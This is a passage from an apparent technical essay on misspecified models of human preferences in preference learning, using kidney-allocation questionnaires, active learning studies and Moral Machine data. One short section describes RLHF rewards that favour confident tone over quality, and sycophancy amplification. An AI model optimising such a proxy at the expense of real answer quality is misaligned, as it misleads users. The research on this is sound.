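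Their smallest example has three responses with true scores of 1, 2 and 0, so the second is best. The class, however, can only score them α, −α and 0, in that order. If annotators mostly compare the first response with the third, the fitted α is positive, because people usually prefer the first. The second response then scores −α, which ranks the best response last. This happens once the first and third responses are compared about 3.7 times as often as each of the other pairs. If all three pairs are equally common, α is about −0.43, which correctly ranks the second response first but wrongly ranks the first response last.

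### Choosing questions with the wrong model

Researchers often use active learning, in which software uses the model fitted so far to pick the most informative next question. Keswani and colleagues tested it in a 2024 simulation study. In each setting, they simulated 50 people, or agents, who compared cases with 3 to 15 features and answered 5 to 50 questions. The learner was always a linear support vector machine, a method that looks for a clear dividing line between the two kinds of answer. It was fitted to the differences between the two cases' features. Its accuracy was the share of 1,000 new comparisons on which it matched the agent.

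They compared three ways of choosing questions:

- The baseline picks pairs at random.
- The version-space method draws 1,000 random pairs and asks about the one that the current model finds closest to a tie. The answer should rule out many of the weights that still fit.
- The Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over possible models and asks about the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most.

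The two active methods differ in how they treat close calls. Suppose the average prediction for a pair is 50 per cent. If every plausible model gives 50 per cent, the answer carries no information about which model is right. If half the models give 95 per cent and half give 5 per cent, the answer carries about 0.71 bits, and the Bayesian method would rank this pair much higher. The version-space method has only one current model, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

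When the agents really were linear, with stable and noiseless preferences, both active methods beat random questions in every setting. The results were much less favourable when the agents' rules lay outside the class:

| The agent's rule | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shallow decision tree | With many features, the Bayesian method was marginally better than random after 30 questions. With few, both active methods were similar to random or worse. |
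| Linear, plus interactions between pairs of features | Accuracy fell as the number of interactions grew. Both active methods could still beat random after 30 questions when there were far fewer interactions than features. |
| Linear, but using features the learner lacks | The more features were missing, the lower the accuracy and the smaller the advantage of active learning. |

Active learning works less well when the rule lies outside the class, because the learner uses the fitted class to choose its questions. In the dependents example, a linear learner with these two features needs to find one number, how many life years each dependent is worth. For our person, the first dependent is worth ten life years and the others are worth nothing. Suppose the learner starts with a range of 0 to 16 and always asks about the midpoint.

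| Question | Person chooses | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dependent, 12 years against none, 20 years | The patient with a dependent | 8 to 16 |
| 2 dependents, 8 years against 1, 20 years | The patient with more years | 8 to 12 |
| 3 dependents, 10 years against 2, 20 years | The patient with more years | 8 to 10 |
| 2 dependents, 11 years against 1, 20 years | The patient with more years | 8 to 9 |

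Every answer is consistent with some linear model, so there is no sign of a problem. But the learner now values every dependent at between eight and nine years, and a model with a value of 8.5 would correctly predict the person's choice in only about 82 per cent of random pairs, compared with 89 per cent for the best linear model. A choice between 1 dependent with 20 years and 3 dependents with 17 would expose the mistake. The learner will never ask about this pair, because it already values two extra dependents at 16 years or more and so treats the answer as known. A random questionnaire would sometimes include such pairs.

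The robotics paper *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) identifies the underlying problem. Methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis might be correct, without checking whether any of them is. The choice of questions also matters, because active learning asks about an unusual set of pairs. This is harmless if the class contains the person's rule. If it does not, the model fits best on those pairs rather than on the ordinary ones people will use it for.

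The study also simulated people who change their minds, as real respondents do. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method generally recovered and overtook random questioning within about ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods were often no better than random questioning, or worse, for the rest of the session. The early answers had influenced both the fitted model and the choice of later questions. The Bayesian method kept its lead even under high noise if the noise affected only the comparison of two finished scores, but active learning had almost no advantage when the weights varied from one question to the next.

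These agents were artificial, and the trees split on random features at random values, which people presumably do not do. The study is therefore better evidence that active learning can lose its advantage than of how often this would happen with real respondents. Keswani and colleagues suggest using the Bayesian method with a larger class, such as one that combines linear models and trees, but how to choose good questions efficiently for such a class remains unsolved.

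### Errors in the model of how people choose

A learner also needs an assumption about how a person's score turns into choices, and that assumption can be wrong even if the score is in the class. Most of the theory on this problem concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone values from what they do. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which wrong assumptions still let a learner infer the right values.

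They found that a learner that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error in that assumption. The Boltzmann model, which extends the Bradley–Terry curve to choices among many actions, tolerates much more. If a person sometimes takes every available action but takes the best ones most often, a learner based on this model will infer values under which the same courses of action are best as under the person's own values, whatever the exact pattern of mistakes. To get the full ranking of courses of action right, the learner can be wrong only about how noisy the person's choices are.

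Skalse and Abate add that these results hardly change if the values must be linear, but this extension assumes that the person's true values are linear too. Their framework also requires that the learner never receives data that is impossible under its model, and no sensible linear score could produce the choices of the person with the threshold. The theorems therefore don't cover the mistake in the dependents example.

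*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a model of human choice will never realistically be entirely free of misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong values or badly wrong ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that both can happen. When actions vary continuously, they can construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but leads the learner to values far from the true ones. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data.

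Hong and colleagues show that the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the average error in the model of the person. Their result requires, roughly, that once a person favours an option, making it more valuable never turns them away from it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. This seems reasonable for most choices, though they give a simple navigation problem that violates it. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), using the standard model for people who were irrational in ways it does not describe did far more damage than the irrationality itself, so the size of the error in the model matters in practice.

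The learner can also be wrong about the options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer a taste for flashy packaging and high prices. In their simulations of robots crossing grids with patches of lava, the worst errors arose when the person's real options were all poor. The person picked the least bad route, but the robot wrongly assumed that better routes were available. The chosen route then looked like the worst option, so the robot inferred that the person liked lava. This kind of error reduced true reward by 2.06 points on average, compared with 0.23 or less for each of the other kinds.

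Pairwise comparisons avoid most of this problem because the respondent sees exactly two options. A system trained on a hospital's past allocations would lack that protection. If the surgeons had passed over a patient only because the kidney did not match, a system built on the assumption that they had considered everyone might count this as disapproval of that patient.

### From predicting judgments to acting on them

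Accuracy on random pairs counts every pair equally, but a system that allocates kidneys acts only on the cases with the highest scores, so the harm depends on how wrong the score is for cases that can reach the top. If the learned score is always within ε of the person's own, the case it ranks first is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the score can overrate the former by ε and underrate the latter by ε. For 0 to 3 dependents, the linear score overrates a patient by at most 0.6 points and underrates one by at most 0.8, so the worst possible loss is 1.4 points, or seven life years. The typical loss is much smaller. Among 100 patients drawn from the population described earlier, the patient with the highest linear score is only about half a life year below the person's first choice.

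Patients with larger families may later join the list. A patient with eight dependents who would gain 5 years would get a linear score of 5.8, while a patient with one dependent who would gain 25 years would get 5.6. The system would choose the first patient, giving up 20 years of life, even though the person cares equally about both families. The 89 per cent accuracy did not reflect this error because the person was never asked about such patients.

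This is a greater danger for systems that create their options than for systems that pick from a list. A language model trained to maximise a score can produce outputs unlike any that people compared. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable an output really is, s is some other property that the preference data happened to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the first. Suppose α is 0.8 and s is a confident tone. A good answer in a hesitant tone, with q = 0.7 and s = 0.2, gets 0.60. A worse answer in a very confident tone, with q = 0.55 and s = 1, gets 0.64, so optimisation favours it. If good answers in the training data were usually confident, r would have predicted people's choices well, and the problem would appear only once the system started producing confidence for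 its own sake. The paper includes an example in which training on a reward that looked predictive lowers the share of outputs people would accept.

DPO can make a system worse in a similar way. In the example with three responses, Gopalan and colleagues start from a model that gives each response equally often. When the first and third responses make up most of the comparisons, training makes the best response rarer and lowers the average true score. Their remedy adds auxiliary variables that let the fit reach scores the language model could not otherwise express. In their tests, this method matched held-out human preferences better than standard DPO.

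Widening the class of scores does not remove every such problem, because no single score can reproduce preferences that run in a circle. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses, a, b, c and d, in which people choose b over d 98 per cent of the time, d over c 94 per cent and c over b 64 per cent. The average log-odds of the comparisons favour a and b over c and d, but the best-fitting scores favour c and d. The example is somewhat fragile because the 98 per cent figure dominates the log-odds. If pairs come up in proportion to how often the system gives each response, a and b win only 48 per cent of their comparisons with c and d.

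Theory has only begun to explain how a misspecified score leads to a bad decision. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a class may contain one score that fits the preferences well and another that leads to better behaviour, but does not analyse this case. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) assumes linear rewards and suggests handling other kinds by adding an approximation error to its final guarantee. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives a bound for the related problem of finding the best option with a linear model that is slightly wrong. It shows that the loss can be limited to the order of the largest misfit times the square root of the number of features. This bound is useful only if the misfit is small for every option, not just on average.

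### When a wrong class does no harm

Misspecification is harmless if the system handles only cases where the difference doesn't matter. If every patient has either no dependents or one, a linear score represents the threshold rule perfectly. It also does so if every patient has at least one dependent, provided the questionnaire described only such patients. Smooth curves cause even less trouble, since any of them is nearly straight over a short enough range. A hospital could therefore let the model rank only patients who resemble those in the questionnaire, and send a patient with eight dependents to a committee. That would limit the size of the errors, though patients with one dependent could still be ranked too low.

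Misjudging how noisy someone's answers are is also mostly harmless when the system needs only a ranking, since rescaling all the weights leaves the order of patients unchanged. It matters if the system uses the size of the gap between patients' scores, for instance to decide when a case is close enough to need a human.

More surprisingly, Freedman and colleagues prove that a robot's error about the choice set can have an expected loss of exactly zero. This holds when the person would pick the same option from the real set and the assumed one, and when swapping the two sets gives an equally likely situation. Each case in which the robot does worse than it would have done with the right assumption is then matched by an equally likely case in which it does better by the same amount. This is an average over many situations, however, so the error could still harm a patient in any one of them.

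## Can one tell a wrong class from noise or a change of mind?

Suppose a model fitted to someone's answers predicts they will choose patient B, but they choose patient A. The person's rule may lie outside the hypothesis class, in which case the model was always going to get pairs like this wrong. Or the person may have wavered on a close call and might choose B if we asked again, which is response noise. Or they may have changed their view since giving the answers the model learned from. We would address a wrong class by choosing a different one, noise by collecting more answers, and a change of view by collecting newer answers.

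A single wrong prediction could come from a wrong hypothesis class, noise or a change of mind, but repeating the question can help to tell them apart. For example, three people might each judge the same hard pair twice a session for ten sessions. Each person's stability is the share of their answers that match their more common choice.

| Person | Stability | Sessions with two different answers |
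|---|---|---|
| Wavers, choosing A with probability 0.7 each time | About 70% | About 42% |
| Chooses A in the first seven sessions and B in the last three | 70% | None |
| Always chooses A, though the best model in the class predicts B | 100% | None |

The repeats within a session distinguish the person who wavers from the person who changed their mind, which stability alone does not. The third person's answers never change, and the model gets all twenty wrong. A model with too few answers to learn from could make the same mistake, but more answers would correct it.

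### The same six questions for two weeks

For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked online participants to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, and in the second of the two studies they appeared twice per session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. After exclusions, 19 people remained in the first study and 52 in the second.

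On the three easy pairs in the second study, participants made their usual choice at least 99 per cent of the time. On the three hard pairs, 12 to 14 per cent of answers departed from the person's usual choice. The paper's abstract gives 10 to 18 per cent for controversial pairs across both studies, while its discussion gives 10 to 15. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. These percentages make people look steadier than they are. Someone who departs from their usual choice 14 per cent of the time will give two different answers about 24 per cent of the time when asked the same question twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

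Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. The unusual answers also took longer, for instance 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1 on one of the hard pairs. The number of features to compare does not fully explain the wavering either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as the hard ones did. People wavered most when their fitted scores for the two patients were close, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. But some of this correlation is built in, because the researchers fitted the weights partly to the repeated answers, and contradictory answers about a pair pull its two fitted scores together.

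*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 404 people who completed at least three sessions, 132 of whom completed all five. The patients had eight features: child dependents, life years gained, years waiting, weekly work hours, drinking, past violent crimes, obesity and the chance of rejecting the kidney. In the easiest of the six repeated pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each.

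On average, people departed from their usual choice in 6 to 20 per cent of answers, depending on the pair, and did so less often on the easiest pairs. This time the researchers fitted the weights only to the other comparisons, and people still wavered more when the scores were closer. More wavering also went with longer response times and with models that relied on more features. This is good evidence that much of the inconsistency is response noise on hard choices, though it does not rule out the other explanations. Both papers combine repeats within a session with repeats across sessions, so their stability figures do not distinguish between the first two people in the table.

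### Did people change their rules?

To look for changes of view, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. Their measure of model stability corrects for agreement by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85 per cent of pairs, and each favours the left-hand patient in half of all pairs, chance agreement is 50 per cent and model stability is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.7.

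A low value might mean that the person changed their rule, but it could also come from fitting a model to only 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues had already checked for this in their smaller study by simulating a perfectly consistent person who compares waiting time first, breaks ties by dependents, then by life years, and so on. They gave this simulated person the same questionnaires and fitted a model to each session.

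| Average agreement between session models, second study | Logistic models | Random forests |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 82.7% | 79.6% |
| Simulated person with one fixed rule | 89.3% | 88.6% |

The logistic models therefore disagreed with each other on about 11 per cent of pairs for someone who never wavered or changed their mind, compared with 17 per cent for real people. The 11 per cent comes from the error of fitting a model to so few answers. Misspecification cannot explain it, because the features take only a few values, so a linear score can reproduce the rule exactly by giving each feature enough weight to outweigh all the later ones together.

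Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that participants changed their decision-making models, but noise in people's answers could also produce a difference, and the simulated person's answers had no noise. Suppose a person's eight weights never change and their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, with enough noise that even the true weights would predict only 84 per cent of them. By a rough calculation, logistic models fitted to two separate sets of 60 answers from this person would disagree on about 14 per cent of new pairs. A fairer test would simulate people with fixed rules and realistic noise, and check whether real people's models differ by more than the simulated people's do.

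A rule outside the class can also make session models differ. As the dependents example showed, the best-fitting line depends on which patients appear in the questionnaire, and each session drew new patients at random. The person in that example could therefore have low model stability without changing their rule.

The trend over time is better evidence of a change of mind. If a person's rule is fixed and the noise is steady, the models from sessions one and five should be as similar, on average, as those from sessions one and two. This holds even if the rule is outside the class, as long as each session draws its patients in the same way. Instead, Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was only −0.12. Growing tiredness could produce the same trend by making later answers noisier.

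They also split participants at the median of both stability measures, which gave 147 people stable on both and 153 unstable on both. They trained a small neural network on each person's answers and tested it on answers left out of training. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned on everyone's answers together. The paper's "5-16%" therefore means percentage points, not relative increases.

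When the researchers trained networks on one session and tested them on later ones, errors in the doubly unstable group grew significantly over time for three of the four training sessions. But their regression implies that the error of a network trained on the first session would rise by only about 4 percentage points between the 10th and 240th later questions. At the start, this group's error was about 10 points above the most stable group's. A change of view during those two weeks can therefore explain only a small part of the difference between the groups.

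### A ceiling on accuracy

Some of that difference was unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict someone who answers the same question inconsistently. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings and compare their models with a noise ceiling, which *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) defines as an estimate of how well the true model would perform. If someone repeatedly shown the same pair chooses A 86 per cent of the time, always predicting A is right 86 per cent of the time, and no other fixed prediction does better. The ceiling for a questionnaire is the average of this figure over its pairs.

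Researchers can use the ceiling to measure the error of the person's own rule. If a model falls short of the ceiling, the shortfall must come from the class or from too little data, and only the part due to too little data shrinks as the person answers more questions. In the dependents example, the person never wavers, so the ceiling is 100 per cent and the best linear model's whole shortfall comes from the class. Researchers can also fit a neural network to the same answers and check whether it gets closer to the ceiling.

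In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, random forests predicted 89 per cent of answers on average, and average stability on the repeated pairs was 93 per cent. A better class would not necessarily gain those four points, because the researchers had chosen three of the six repeated pairs to be easy and three to be hard. Most of the questionnaire consisted of random pairs, for which the limit on accuracy could be higher or lower. To measure that limit, they would have to repeat a random sample of ordinary questions.

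Comparing two models on the same people avoids this problem. In the 2025 study, GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups. Since both were predicting the same people, noise is unlikely to explain the difference. GPT-2 was fitted to everyone at once and probably missed differences between individuals.

The estimated ceiling is too high when pairs are repeated only a few times, and too low when a person changes their mind. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has a true ceiling of 50 per cent, but if they see a pair six times, as people with three sessions did, their more common answer will make up 66 per cent of their answers on average. The person in the first table who switched after seven sessions appears to have a ceiling of 70 per cent, but a model refitted after the switch could predict every answer.

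A model can also exceed an estimated ceiling by using a person's earlier answers. *Centaur* (2024), which fine-tuned a language model on data from psychology experiments, reports that the model substantially exceeded the estimated ceiling on two sets of choices. When the model had to predict each answer independently, it reached only about half the ceiling. If answers depend on previous ones, a ceiling that treats them as independent is not a true upper limit on how well a model can predict them.

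### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

Even with unlimited repeats and no noise, choices alone would not show which of a person's answers were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this claim. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any reward function whatever, some planner produces exactly the behaviour observed. In the kidney questionnaire, all these descriptions predict the same answers:

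| What the person wants | How they act on it |
|---|---|
| Priority for patients with higher scores | Usually chooses the patient with the higher score |
| Priority for patients with lower scores | Usually chooses the patient they want less |
| Nothing in particular | Gives these answers regardless |
| To give exactly these answers | Always succeeds |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest description does not help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. A few more lines turn a program for the person's behaviour into a description of someone who wants nothing, or who wants to do exactly what they do. Reversing both the wants and the way of acting on them takes only two minus signs, so the second row of the table is about as simple as the first. A description that people would find reasonable is probably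 longer, because it needs further information about how strong each bias is and when it operates, though Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer and do not prove it.

The person who treats one dependent and three dependents alike may think further dependents make no moral difference, in which case a linear class is wrong. Or they may think each dependent matters but stop counting after the first, in which case the linear class may be right and the assumption about how they choose is wrong. Both explanations predict the same answers to every question, so asking more often can't distinguish them. Yet a system based on the first explanation would ignore the second and third dependents, while one based on the second explanation would count them.

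One objection is that the theorem proves too much, since a similar argument would show that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the initial state of the universe, which physicists manage to do. But how physicists separate the two hardly matters for predicting events, whereas a system that is supposed to correct people's mistakes has to decide what counts as a mistake. The theorem is much less of a problem for a system that only predicts what someone would say, because any of the four descriptions will do.

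A better reply is that modest assumptions are enough to rule out the strange descriptions. The Bradley–Terry model already assumes that people tend to choose what they think is better, which rules out the second row. Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about one another's preferences and errors, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity, and a learner could start from those. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot establish them. I would be cautious about how much shared assumptions can settle, because almost everyone agrees that people usually choose what they prefer, but people agree much less about whether ignoring a third child is a mistake.

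### What reasons and response times add

Evidence about how someone decided can help where their choices do not. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. The action is the same, but the steps that led to it differ. Interpreting those steps still requires an assumption about what they mean, which is harder to justify for a human brain than for a labelled computer program.

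The simplest way to learn about the steps is to ask people. In the kidney interviews, one participant's explanation of why a second child made no difference suggests a real threshold, not a failure to count. But people's accounts of their own decisions are imperfect. At the end of the 2025 study, participants who had completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings differed most from the fitted models among people with stable answers, who tended to use few features but report many. However, the difference between groups was only borderline significant, and a logistic model can also be a wrong description of how someone decides.

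*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) warns that criteria experts state after scoring may be rationalisations, or may reflect a newer view than the one behind the original scores. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5 per cent of the scores stayed the same and the rest moved by one point.

Response times and stated confidence can reveal a wrong class when they conflict with the model's predictions. Suppose the person with the threshold compares a patient with one dependent and a patient with three, each of whom would gain 20 years. This person considers them tied, so they may hesitate, say they are unsure, and choose differently next time. The linear score from the dependents example puts the second patient 1.2 points ahead and gives a 0.77 probability that the person will choose that patient. One slow answer is weak evidence, but repeated hesitation on pairs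 where the model predicts a fairly clear choice would be a reason to doubt its class.

Rewording a question can reveal preferences that people construct on the spot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who construct preferences this way, and may answer differently when the wording changes, from people with no real opinion, who give unstable answers even when a question offers no basis for a preference. The paper adds that consistency is a limited test, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently even if the researcher meant something else.

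### Which view should a system follow?

A system can reasonably follow someone's usual choice if their answers vary only because of noise. But if they have changed their mind, their usual choice may just be the view they held for longer. In the first table, the person who switched after seven sessions chose A in 14 of 20 answers but no longer favors it.

When people's answers change, the later ones are not always better. Keswani and colleagues found that people with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide. Or they might have grown tired and stopped reading the other features, which would make their earlier answers the better guide. Their choices fit both explanations. Giving recent answers more weight would assume the first, and using a method designed to resist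 noise would ignore a real change.

Deciding which answers to discard as noise can also change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from data on whether AI responses were harmful, the majority verdict reversed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

A more defensible rule is to follow the view a person endorses after considering the relevant facts and their own earlier answers. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) gives a reason to prefer reflective judgments, which can take account of consequences and longer-term goals that people overlook in the moment. In a kidney study, researchers could show someone their conflicting answers, ask which they stand by and why, and repeat the question in a later session. If the person gives a reason that applies to other patients, the researchers could check whether their answers about those patients have changed to match.

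But reflection does not always settle on one answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which an argument for one answer to a problem about rational choice sometimes led participants to reverse their earlier judgment of what was rational. So a person's final view may depend on which arguments they hear. This is especially a problem if the AI system supplies the arguments, since, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out, a system can satisfy people's preferences by shaping what they come to want. A hospital could reduce this risk by having someone other than the system's developers present the arguments on both sides, and by keeping the earlier answers so that others can see what changed.

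## Do richer or more human-like classes do better?

Linear models miss some of the ways people judge, so researchers have tried wider classes. Some use neural networks and other flexible models, while others build a class from the steps people seem to follow when they decide. Neither approach has yet predicted people's choices much better than a good linear model, though both have revealed patterns that a plain linear model misses.

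### A neural network and fifteen million answers

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, compared a neural network with simpler models on the Moral Machine data. They used 15,226,477 answers to dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their main linear model scores each group by

v(group) = Σ uᵢnᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

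The first sum covers 20 types of character, such as girl, doctor or dog, where nᵢ is the number of that type in the group and uᵢ is the value of each. The second covers two principles, where fₘ is 1 if the principle applies to the group and λₘ is its strength. A group loses points if saving it requires the car to swerve, and also if its members are crossing illegally. This gives 22 weights. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the two groups' scores into a probability.

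The network had over 3,000 parameters. It received the same information as the linear model, but in the network any fact about a dilemma could change the effect of any other. Agrawal and colleagues trained both models on samples of different sizes and tested them on dilemmas not used in training. The linear model did well even when trained on small samples and hardly improved with larger ones. The network did badly when trained on small samples but overtook the linear model once the samples were large enough.

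| Model | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The two principles only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Both (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| The more common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is a ceiling for any model that predicts the same answer for everyone. It is slightly too high, because Agrawal and colleagues calculated it from the same answers they used it to predict. A better model of this kind could therefore remove at most 4.8 points of the linear model's error, and the network removed 1.2 of them. Most of the remaining error comes from people disagreeing with each other or with themselves, which no such model can predict.

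This is the trade-off between approximation error and estimation error. The network's hypothesis class was wide enough to contain a better rule, but finding that rule took a great many answers. Agrawal and colleagues could pool the answers of millions of people because they only wanted to predict a typical respondent, but someone modelling one person has far fewer answers to learn from.

### Finding what the linear model missed

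Agrawal and colleagues used the network to find out what the linear model lacked, and did not propose replacing it with the network.

The usual way to improve a model is to look at its largest errors and ask what they have in common. In a very large dataset, however, the largest errors are often flukes. If 100 people answer a dilemma on which the public is evenly split, the observed share will typically be about 5 percentage points off. Among 10,000 such dilemmas, luck alone would put the worst one off by about 20 points. In symbols, let f be the true share of people who would choose one side, y the observed share and g the linear model's prediction. Then

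average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Agrawal and colleagues replaced y with the network's prediction, which draws on many similar dilemmas at once and so depends less on luck in any one of them. This helps once the network's own errors add less to the comparison than the noise did. They could not check that condition directly, so they took the network's overtaking the linear model as a sign that it held. Their procedure then had four steps:

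1. Fit the linear model and the network to the same answers.
2. List the dilemmas on which their predictions differ most.
3. Work out what those dilemmas have in common, and add it to the linear model as a new feature.
4. Refit the linear model and repeat until it is about as accurate as the network.

In the first round, the largest differences came from dilemmas in which the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. The linear model's two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. In one such dilemma, it predicted that 70 per cent of people would let the car hit the person, while the network predicted 27 per cent and the true figure was 30. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle that favours humans over animals. Another group of errors led them to add a principle that favours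 the young over the old. The Moral Machine's designers had built six contrasts into the dilemmas, including these two, so Agrawal and colleagues added the other four as well.

| Version of the linear model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 75.6% |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| With pairs of conditions, such as a contrast and a crossing signal | 76.4% |
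| With combinations of three conditions | 76.8% |

The final version matched the network's accuracy but remained very slightly behind on a second metric, which measures how well a model ranks dilemmas by how likely people are to choose a given side.

Comparing the linear model with the raw answers would have started the search for missing principles with a misleading dilemma. In this dilemma, which had the largest mismatch, 99.4 per cent of 649 people apparently let the car kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. Only 11 to 26 per cent did so in 44 similar dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues treat this as noise, but chance could hardly produce such a gap among 649 independent answers. A recording fault or repeated submissions seem more likely. Either way, adding a principle to explain the gap would have been a mistake.

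An automatic search did much worse. Agrawal and colleagues gave a statistical procedure 1,562 features, including combinations of two or three of the original ones, and let it discard those that did not help. Its accuracy never exceeded 75.9 per cent, below that of the hand-built model's first revision. Whether a dilemma sets humans against animals depends on all 20 character types, since a single human on the wrong side changes the answer. Combinations of three features can't express that, however many of them a model contains. A much larger class can therefore still leave out a rule that a person can state in a few words.

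The repaired model is still a weighted sum, but the dependence between features is now built into the features themselves, as defenders of additivity say it can be. Agrawal and colleagues call the result entirely interpretable, which slightly overstates it, because the model has over 200 weights and many of them overlap. A dog has a weight of 0.333 and an old man 0.271, but a separate weight of 1.034 favours humans over animals, so the first two weights don't mean that people would rather save the dog. To find out what the model implies about old men, one has to add up every weight that applies to a particular dilemma.

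### Testing the discoveries on new people

A search through millions of answers will find some accidental patterns. Agrawal and colleagues therefore preregistered predictions about three effects from their search and tested them on 2,086 new participants, each of whom judged 14 dilemmas designed for these tests.

The first effect was that participants were less likely to save a person over a dog if the person was a criminal. They saved criminals 63 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the dilemma, and other people 79 to 91 per cent of the time. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

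The second, which they call the age of responsibility, concerns children who cross illegally. Suppose people choose between a girl and an old woman, and then between the same two with a younger woman added to each side. In the original linear model, the added women cancel out:

[u(girl) + u(woman)] − [u(old woman) + u(woman)] = u(girl) − u(old woman)

The Moral Machine data showed little difference between the two dilemmas when the girl's side was crossing legally. When it was crossing illegally, people were less willing to save the girl's side if an adult was with her. Perhaps they excused a child for breaking the rule but expected an adult to know better. In the new experiment, three of the four predicted differences were significant. However, the published results table shows them in the opposite direction from the text and the original data. The table's columns may be mislabelled, but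 this confirmation is less secure than the others.

The third effect concerns dilemmas without a crossing signal, in which nobody knows who had the right of way. When the car was heading for someone participants tended to favour, such as a woman rather than a man, they treated the case as roughly halfway between legal and illegal crossing. When it was heading for the less favoured person, they treated that person almost as if they were crossing illegally. For example, when the car was heading for a man, 14 per cent saved him, while the midpoint between the legal and illegal cases was 25 per cent. All four predicted differences were significant. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people may assume guilt when it supports the choice they already want to make.

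This last effect is a good reason to be careful about treating a more accurate model as a better guide. The repaired model predicts people better partly because it includes a tendency that many of them might disown if someone pointed it out.

### Rules that edit features and then combine them

In the interviews, people choosing between kidney patients often simplified each feature before weighing it. Cousins and colleagues based a class of two-stage models on this.

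In the first stage, an editing rule converts each feature of a patient into a number. It might ignore the feature, leave it unchanged, record only whether it passes a threshold, or apply a curve that flattens as the value rises. The rule for one feature may depend on another, so life years could count for more when a patient has no dependents. In the second stage, a fixed rule uses both patients' edited numbers to choose between them. It might be the Bradley–Terry model, a count of how many features favour each patient, or a rule that decides by the most prominent feature on which they differ.

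To justify the class, Cousins and colleagues list five axioms about the probability that a person chooses one case over another:

1. Swapping the positions of the two cases does not change which one the person tends to choose.
2. The probability of choosing x over z is a continuous function of two others, the probability of choosing x over y and that of choosing y over z.
3. For every case and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is some other case against which the person would choose the first with exactly that probability.
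4. If we change two different features of a case, the separate effects of the changes are enough to work out their joint effect.
5. The same holds for every feature outside a chosen set of context features, which may alter the effects of the others.

They then prove what form the person's choices must take under different combinations of these axioms.

| Axioms | What follows |
|---|---|
| 1, for a set of cases that one could list | Each case has a number, and the choice depends on the difference between the two numbers |
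| 1 to 3 | Each case has a score, and the probability of choosing it rises along an S-shaped curve with its lead over the other |
| 1 to 4 | The score is also a sum of separate curves, one for each feature |
| 1 to 3, and 5 | As above, but the curves may change with the context features |

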